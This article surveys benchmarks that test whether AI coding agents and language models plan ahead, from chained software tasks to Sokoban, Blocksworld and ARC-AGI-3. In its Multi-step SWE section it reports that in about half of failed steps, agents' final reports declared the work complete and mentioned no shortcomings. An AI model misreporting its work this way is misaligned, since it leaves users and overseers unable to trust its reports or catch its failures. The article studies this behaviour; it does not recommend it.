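- precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Here "required" counts the tests the milestone should make pass, "fixed" counts those the agent makes pass, and "broken" counts the tests that should have kept passing but now fail. The average milestone has 17 tests to fix and more than 6,000 to preserve. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 100 others has a recall of 100%, a precision of 15% and a score of 26%.

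If an agent breaks a test early, the failure appears to count against later milestones until the agent repairs it. One ordinary bug can therefore lower many scores, even if the agent does everything else well. Deng and colleagues found this pattern in the results. Recall kept growing at a steady rate through the sequence while precision levelled off, so agents could still add new features but kept breaking old ones. No agent completed more than 13.4% of milestones with every test passing, and most of the milestones completed this way came early.

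For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers traced each broken test to an original cause, using another model to assign the labels. That model attributed about 57% of the recorded events to logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing but wrote faulty code. The other two labels covered missing parts and unnecessary changes. None of the three labels refers to planning, so a design that suited the current milestone but obstructed a later one would have to receive one of them.

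The paper does describe one such choice, in the command shell nushell. The developers' version of a type-checking error stores the expected type as structured data that other code can examine, while an agent's version stores it as plain text. Both versions pass all the tests for the new feature, but later code can't easily work with the text version. Deng and colleagues call this architectural debt that compounds across milestones, though the example doesn't show a later milestone failing because of it.

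### Mistakes in the transcript

Like inherited code, a model's own earlier mistakes can make later steps harder, because the model reads its previous answers. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes on a task that needs no lookahead. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions supplied the whole plan, one word at a time, and no choice affected what the model would have to do later.

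Models still failed as the task grew longer. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of its runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. Its accuracy per turn also declined, so the compounding formula's assumption of a constant p didn't hold.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though the length and format of the history stayed the same. Very large models were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but they also got worse with more errors in it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of text will tend to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

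Models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each new answer without referring to the old ones, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation. The problem may therefore matter less for current coding agents, most of which use reasoning models. Consistent with this, ChainSWE agents that kept their conversation solved about as many bugs as agents that started a new one. The harm in that experiment came from the code the agents had left behind.

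Adding numbers is also very different from repairing software, where a test can expose a wrong answer. But the experiment shows that accuracy can fall over a long run for reasons unrelated to planning. A decline in a coding benchmark could have the same cause, or failing runs could simply grow longer. In SWE-Marathon, for example, none of the 71 runs that compressed their history partway through succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Peng and colleagues point out that compression may have caused those failures or may have happened more often in runs that were already going badly.

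### Agents that extend their own programs

Three other suites make agents keep building on their own code, but without running the same stages from a correct starting point:

| Suite | What the agent works on | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | A new program whose specification keeps changing | 36 problems, 196 checkpoints | No problem completed; the best agent passed 14.8% of checkpoints |
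| SWE-Chain | Successive releases of a Python package | 12 chains, 155 upgrades | 44.8% average resolving rate over nine set-ups |
| Multi-step SWE | Large programs, through upgrades, new features, migrations or speed improvements | 69 chains, 574 steps | The best model completed 18.5% of its runs |

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses problems designed to require decisions about architecture and leaves the program's internal structure to the agent. This makes it the closest of the three suites to the customer-records example, where the agent chooses the storage format. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' programs were 2.3 times as verbose and, by the paper's measure of structural erosion, 2.0 times as eroded. Erosion increased during 77% of the runs. The human projects also got worse over their histories, but less often and by less.

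These measurements fit a myopic agent that adds each feature in the quickest way and lets the structure decay, but they don't show that the decay caused the failures. An agent could write verbose code that works, and a checkpoint can fail because of a bug in well-organised code. *SWE-Chain* (2026) has a similar limitation. It finds that agents struggle to carry their changes from release to release without breaking existing functions, but a careless edit can cause a regression as easily as a poor early design can.

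*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has the largest steps. Each chain has 5 to 15 steps, and an agent gets two to four hours for each step. One chain starts with an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, written in Java, and then updates it to each later version up to 5.5. Nine models each attempted every chain four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 18.5% of its runs and passing 56.8% of its steps. Of the 69 chains, 38 were not completed by any model.

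Compounding an average success rate over easy and hard chains can greatly underestimate how many chains an agent completes. For the median chain of eight steps, it predicts about 1% (0.568^8), compared with the observed 18.5%. An agent that passes every step of some chains and almost none of others will complete far more chains than one that spreads the same number of successes evenly. Peng and colleagues therefore insist on multiplying the rates within each task before averaging across tasks. They also require rates measured from correct starting points. Zeng and colleagues leave that measurement to future work, so nobody can yet calculate a residual for this suite.

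Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Faulty inherited code would produce this gap, but so would differences in difficulty between chains, since an agent that fails one step of a hard chain will probably fail the next. In most chains, the tests for a step also recheck earlier behaviour, so a single unrepaired bug can make an agent fail two steps in a row.

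Version upgrades had the lowest success rate, at 2.9% across all models, compared with 15.0% for speed improvements. An upgrade often changes behaviour that the agent built earlier. Lua 5.3, for instance, introduces a separate integer type that changes the results of some calculations, and this could be hard to add to an interpreter built around a single number type. But an upgrade chain also requires the agent to write a complete system from scratch first, and in one case the reference solution for that step alone is about 37,000 lines. An agent working on speed starts with a library that already works. The low success rate on upgrades could come from inflexible early designs or from the size of the first step.

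In 52% of failed steps, the agent's final report declared the work complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26%, the agent named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Time ran out, or nearly did, in only 12%. In one chain about laying out web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered that kind of layout, while 22 hidden tests did. The agent needed to check its program against something more reliable than its own reading of the specification, which looking further ahead would not have provided.

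### Choosing a design before the next request arrives

An agent can plan for a later request only if it knows or can guess what the request will be. In ChainSWE, it sees only the current issue. In SWE-Milestone, an external planner releases each milestone after the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. The SWE-Milestone paper describes this as separating roadmap planning from implementation. In Multi-step SWE, every step comes with its own instruction. Nobody tells the agent what comes next in these chains, so if it chooses a poor structure at the start, it hasn't overlooked a known consequence.

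Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their later tests rely on details that nobody could infer from the earlier issues. If the developers reorganised five files while fixing a bug and the issue mentioned only two, an agent might make a reasonable repair in those two and still fail the next bug's tests. Neither planning nor good design can reliably satisfy a hidden requirement like this.

What these suites can test is adaptable design, the ability to write code that will be easy to change in ways that are likely but not certain. In the customer-records program, text lines lead the indexed database by 7 points to 5 until the speed test, which costs them 10 points and the database none. Let p now be the probability that the speed test arrives. The expected totals are

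- text lines: 7 − 10p
- indexed database: 5

The database is the better choice only if p is above 20%. An agent that knows the speed test is coming should always choose the database, but one that thinks the test is unlikely should choose text lines. If the test comes anyway, that agent was unlucky rather than short-sighted. Programmers face this trade-off constantly, and preparing for every possible request also bloats the code.

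The chains in Multi-step SWE follow public histories, so models may sometimes have information about later steps that their instructions leave out. For example, a model asked for Lua 5.1 could leave room for the integers in Lua 5.3, but it would still have to guess that it will be asked for the later version.

To separate planning from adaptable design, researchers could give two groups of agents the same chain of requests, one at a time, with the same tests and budgets, but show one group the complete list before it starts. If the informed agents chose different structures at the start and did better at the end, they would be using knowledge of later steps to make an early choice. If they did no better, either the early choices don't matter much or the agents fail to use what they know. Starting some agents with a good structure would distinguish those two cases.

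### What grading one issue at a time leaves out

Despite their limits, chained tasks require an agent to build on its earlier choices. SWE-bench doesn't, because every task starts from the developers' code. An agent could store customer records as lines of text, pass the tests for saving and loading, and never get a later request that this format makes hard to implement.

Maintainers have reason to care about such problems because they have to keep the code they accept. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

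The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. METR concludes that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the models' patches that pass the tests.

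Only some of the rejections concern later work on the code. Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, including verbose code and departures from the project's standards, which can make later changes harder. Other patches broke different code or didn't properly fix the bug, and better tests could catch these immediate faults. METR also warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, whereas human developers normally can, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

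The maintainers were predicting later problems, but the study didn't follow the code long enough to see whether they occurred. Researchers could check by giving agents the project's next issue, starting some from a patch that maintainers accepted and others from one that passed the same tests but that maintainers rejected for its quality. If agents solved the next issue less often from the rejected patches, that would show that patches the original benchmark scored as complete successes can make later work harder.

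## Benchmarks built to require deep planning

A puzzle's designer writes all the rules, so a program can often work out how long the shortest solution is and which first moves still lead to a solution. Nobody can calculate the shortest repair for a Django bug, or list every early edit that would make a later one impossible.

Designers can make a puzzle require lookahead in several ways. They can include dead ends, so that no later move makes up for a bad early one. They can supply just enough of a resource, such as fuel, that an agent that wastes it early runs out later. They can also adjust how far ahead an agent must look by placing the consequence of its first choice three moves away or thirty. Many suites also require the whole plan in a single answer, which removes the feedback that lets a coding agent find its mistakes by running the code.

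### A box in a corner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them. In this small invented map, `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` the box and the dot its target:

```
######
#   .#
#@$ ##
#  ###
######
```

Pushing the box right on the first move loses the game, although no other first move brings the box closer to the target. The push takes it from three squares away to two, counting horizontal and vertical steps, but leaves it with walls to its right and below. The player would have to stand inside one of those walls to push it out.

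The solution takes seven moves: down, right, up (which pushes the box into the top row), left, up, right, right. Suppose a policy scores positions by the box's distance from the target. If it considers one or two moves, it pushes right. If it considers three to five, both routes get the box to within two squares of the target, so they score the same. The winning route scores better only at k = 6, which covers the present move and five future ones.

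A player who knows that a box can't be moved out of a corner can reject the first push without looking ahead. An undo button would also remove the need for lookahead, because the player could push, see that the box was stuck and take the move back.

### PlanBench and its disguised versions

Blocksworld is an older puzzle about rearranging stacks of lettered blocks. Under the rules in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal but buries A under two blocks, so the task takes ten actions instead of six. The hand can reverse every action, so Blocksworld has no dead ends, and a bad first move only makes the plan longer.

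PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues released in 2023, turns formal problems like this into English prompts. Its domains include Blocksworld and Logistics, which involves delivering parcels. According to *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but renames the objects and their relations. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) used a "deceptive" version of the renaming. A model that solves the original problems but fails the renamed ones was probably relying on familiar words or remembered examples.

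PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, so they are too easy for current models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) therefore tests language models on 360 newly generated, harder tasks in eight domains, some with as many as 477 blocks. The models had no tools and wrote each plan themselves. The classical planners in the comparison had 30 minutes per task. In a second round, random strings replaced every meaningful name.

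| System | Solved with ordinary names, of 360 | Solved with random names, of 360 | Sokoban with ordinary names, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 15 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 21 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 22 |

Scorpion Maidu had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the older claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for tasks like these. Familiarity with a domain still helps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Sokoban and Blocksworld even under random names. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the original names.

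Many of these tasks require long plans but little lookahead. GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator puzzle, where the controller can serve the passengers one at a time. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. Adding dead ends to a task doesn't always make lookahead necessary. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way path collecting single-use spanners and can't go back for any left behind, but taking every spanner is enough to avoid getting stuck. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved all 45 Spanner tasks. Both models trailed the planners on Sokoban, which has no such general rule.

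A known shortest plan can help to separate recipes from search. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, built Blocksworld tasks in which n target blocks, each in a different tower, must form a new tower. The shortest plan has

C = Σ 2d(b) + 2(n − 1)

actions, where d(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. With three targets under seven, four and three blocks, that makes 2 × 14 + 2 × 2 = 32. Gemini 3 Pro produced shortest plans for some tasks with over 100 targets, while the planner LAMA ran into trouble at about 25. But clearing each target and stacking the targets in order already gives the shortest plan, so the task demands no comparison of alternatives.

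Bohnet and colleagues then put two targets in each tower, where that recipe can waste moves. Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but the share it solved in the fewest moves fell from 21% to 10%. (The 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans for the simpler version were always optimal.) The model probably kept using a clearing routine even when finding a shorter plan required working out how the two targets interfered.

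### Separate questions about planning

*ACPBench* (2024) breaks planning into seven kinds of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A later version, ACPBench Hard, has eight kinds of open-ended questions. Some questions cover which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others cover whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. These come closest to what Sokoban demands, because an agent that can tell when a goal has become unreachable can recognise a dead end.

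Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the 1,040 questions in ACPBench Hard to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They found that two abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one, with

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ is the model's level in each ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the first part and 20% on the second answers correctly 19% of the time.

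Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which covers single actions and their effects, but hardly improved the second, which covers what is reachable. Huang and colleagues also had models record visited states and dead ends in files, but this brought no overall gain over ordinary reasoning for seven of the eight models that could use the set-up.

The evidence for two abilities is fairly weak. Assuming two abilities instead of one raised accuracy in predicting unseen answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%, and the study included no frontier models. If the pattern holds for larger models, though, a model could get steadily better at judging individual edits while improving much less at noticing that a design can no longer work.

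### Longer puzzles and deeper ones

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between. The corridor's length can be set from 5 to 100 squares. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B all did much worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and Monti and colleagues suggest that this reflects a basic limit on forward planning.

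But the player only has to keep walking towards the target, so a myopic policy solves every map, whatever its length. The models had to write out the exact number of moves, and Monti and colleagues trace most of the errors to counting. Such errors compound, so a model that loses count on 1% of steps gets through 100 moves only 37% of the time. To adjust lookahead instead of length, a designer could start from the corner map and lengthen the walk between the first push and the second, so that the good route's advantage would appear later.

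Some puzzles are still hard for late-2026 models. In *MindTopo* (2026), a suite of topological puzzles, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy level, it scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%. Every model did worse on planning tasks than on reasoning tasks, but the gap doesn't isolate the difficulty of lookahead, because a plan may also contain more steps to get wrong.

Travel and scheduling benchmarks get their difficulty from constraints. NATURAL PLAN, released in 2024, includes trip planning and calendar scheduling. The prompt supplies all the flights or free hours, so the model doesn't have to search for information. Suppose a trip must visit Paris, Rome and Athens once each, and the only flights connect Paris with Rome and Rome with Athens. A traveller who starts in Rome gets stuck in the second city. Ten cities can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, too many to check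 by hand.

A planner writing out a trip can start with the city that has the fewest connections and fit the others around it, instead of working forward from the first day. A hard scheduling problem may therefore require careful bookkeeping more than deep lookahead. *HeroBench* (2025) comes closer to testing planning under scarcity. It requires a complete plan in a game world with many interdependent rules and numerical limits. Scores fell as tasks became longer, dependencies deeper and the limits more important. Even the strongest reasoning models of the time could not reliably solve the hardest tasks.

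### Search trees from a board game

A correct plan doesn't show how far a model looked ahead to find it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this from models' written reasoning in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board until one has four in a line. Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games. The commercial models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers only the 14 models with complete open traces and provides no direct evidence about the late-2026 frontier.

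GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the model considered. The average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, and no model averaged more than 3.48. That count includes the move under consideration, like k in the theory, so the typical model looked less than one move beyond it. An earlier study estimated people's depth at 4 to 6 moves in the same game. The comparison is rough because that study inferred depth from people's moves, while Chen and colleagues measured it from the models' written reasoning.

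Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper parts of each tree affected the choice of move. Suppose move X leads to a position worth 3 and move Y to one worth 2, but the opponent's best reply cuts X to −5 and Y to 1. A player who uses the whole tree chooses Y, and one who ignores the replies chooses X. They fitted statistical models of both kinds of player. The statistical model without the deeper positions predicted the moves better for every language model they fitted. It was the only one of the two to predict the move correctly on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the model that used the whole tree.

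They also edited the reasoning of three models and had each model choose its move again. Deleting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move's immediate result cut the share of changed choices to 2.5% to 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 points.

This is the most direct evidence so far that models can write out lookahead without using it. It isn't conclusive, because a paragraph about the immediate result could contain a conclusion the model reached by looking deeper. The model could also still see the board, so it could have worked out the replies again. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep positions may be sensible if a model's picture of the board becomes unreliable after a few imagined moves.

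### Plans inside the network

Models might also plan without writing anything down. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on networks, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal state partway through its reasoning. They did this for Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the study's 12 tasks.

In one task, the smaller model had to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, early states contained some rough information about the answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models plan only a short way ahead.

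That may be too strict a test for having a plan. A person can plan to count the digits and then check whether the total is odd before knowing the answer. Similarly, an agent can plan to reproduce a bug, find its cause and fix it before knowing what the fix will be. So the experiment gives good evidence that the models had not secretly worked out the answer in advance, but much weaker evidence about whether they had chosen a method.

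Language models sometimes plan on a much smaller scale while writing code. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for internal features that represented a later token and also changed the tokens leading up to it. In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to sort pairs by their second element. While it was writing a comma, a feature already favoured the `1` it would need eight tokens later to select that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. On similar tasks, the model sometimes planned like this and sometimes chose each token without planning ahead. But eight tokens make up only part of a line of code, which is much less than a sequence of edits.

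### ARC-AGI-3 and the discovery of rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives players no rules. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few buttons and sometimes a pointer, and must learn by playing how the game works and what counts as winning. The benchmark is meant to test exploration, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered for inclusion only games that at least two finished.

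A model has to be efficient as well as successful. For each completed level, the score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more. In SWE-bench, an agent can explore and undo its mistakes without lowering its score, but here wasted actions reduce it.

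In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, while the top score on SWE-bench Verified had already reached 80.9%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra got that score in the adapted set-up and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

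The two set-ups differ mainly in what the model remembers. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard one carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, while the adapted one preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The technology site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none". The model may have planned without extended reasoning, but its low scores in the standard set-up were probably due more to losing track of what it had learned than to shallow lookahead.

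Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also suggest that planning was not the main obstacle when ARC-AGI-3 launched. With the rules in writing, the model solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks than a competition-winning planner did, but it scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. There it also had to discover the rules, interpret the grid and avoid wasting actions, and the score doesn't separate failures at these from failures at planning.

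Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, did try to separate rule discovery from planning. They recorded people thinking aloud during the 25 public games and compared them with published runs by AI systems. All the runs in this table were successful:

| | People, 144 runs | AI systems, 119 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions about a rule | 15 | 593 |
| Times the player admitted not understanding a rule | 79 | 29 |
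| Attempts that missed their goal | 1,002 | 822 |
| Missed attempts that the player recovered from | 916 | 728 |
| Average actions per level after recognising all the main rules | 95.1 | 49.2 |

The last row shows that players still have a good deal left to play after they know the rules, so the games involve more than discovering the rules. But Liu and colleagues count every missed goal as a planning failure, and some happen because the player doesn't yet know a rule. In one game, a person planned to position an orange object and then a yellow one, then found that moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. Players recovered from about nine in ten missed attempts, which suggests that dead ends were rare or easy to escape, although a sample of successful runs would leave out the worst dead ends.

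Systematic exploration can also replace some of the planning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a method that keeps a map of the states it has visited and tries visually promising actions first. The method did much better than the leading language models of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend that future games require longer plans and deeper chains of subgoals.

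### How the puzzles compare with SWE-bench

| | SWE-bench | PlanBench's Blocksworld | Sokoban | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ends | Rare, apart from running out of turns or money | None | Common, except in bare corridors | In some games, but the player can restart a level |
| Undo | Yes, through version control | Only in the model's reasoning before it answers | Only in the model's reasoning before it answers | In some games, and wasted actions lower the score |
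| Feedback | Existing tests and the agent's own tests | None before the full plan | None before the full plan | A new picture after every action |
| Known optimum | No | Yes | Yes, for maps small enough to search | No, only a human baseline |
| Useful prior knowledge | A great deal, sometimes including the fix | A standard recipe, harder to recognise under new names | The rules and common traps | Basic ideas about objects, space and physics |
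| Realism | Real bugs in real projects | Low | Low | Low |

The Sokoban column describes suites that require a whole plan at once. Sokoban would demand much less lookahead if the player could move one step at a time and undo moves, and SWE-bench would demand more if an agent had to submit its patch without running anything.

One objection to using puzzles to test lookahead is that a model can write a program to solve them. The corner map has at most 72 arrangements of player and box, so a model could write a short search program to check them all without looking ahead itself. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) found that programs written by language models were competitive with classical planners on easy domains. The winning entry in the first milestone contest for ARC-AGI-3 was a small open model that treated each game as a coding problem, writing and running Python (ARC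 Prize, 2026).

Corrêa and colleagues avoided this by turning tools off. The test then measures the model's own planning, but it is less like real work, because a programmer with a hard scheduling problem would use a solver. A solver needs a correct description of the problem, however. When Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner for the corridor puzzles, its results improved only modestly, because it often described the corridor wrongly.

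It is also unclear how well puzzle scores predict practical work. On the repository repair tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%. On the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, about 60 points below GPT-6 Astra even in the standard set-up. The ARC-AGI-3 gap could come from exploration, memory or perception as well as planning, and two models are too few to measure a correlation.

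A correlation across many models would also be hard to interpret, because newer models tend to be better at both repairing code and solving puzzles. The scores would rise together even if the two kinds of task shared no planning ability. Researchers could compare models that do equally well on single repairs and check whether the ones that plan better on puzzles also complete more of the chained software tasks. They could also apply Huang and colleagues' method to puzzle questions and repository tasks together to see whether the ability to judge what is reachable helps explain which repairs a model gets right.
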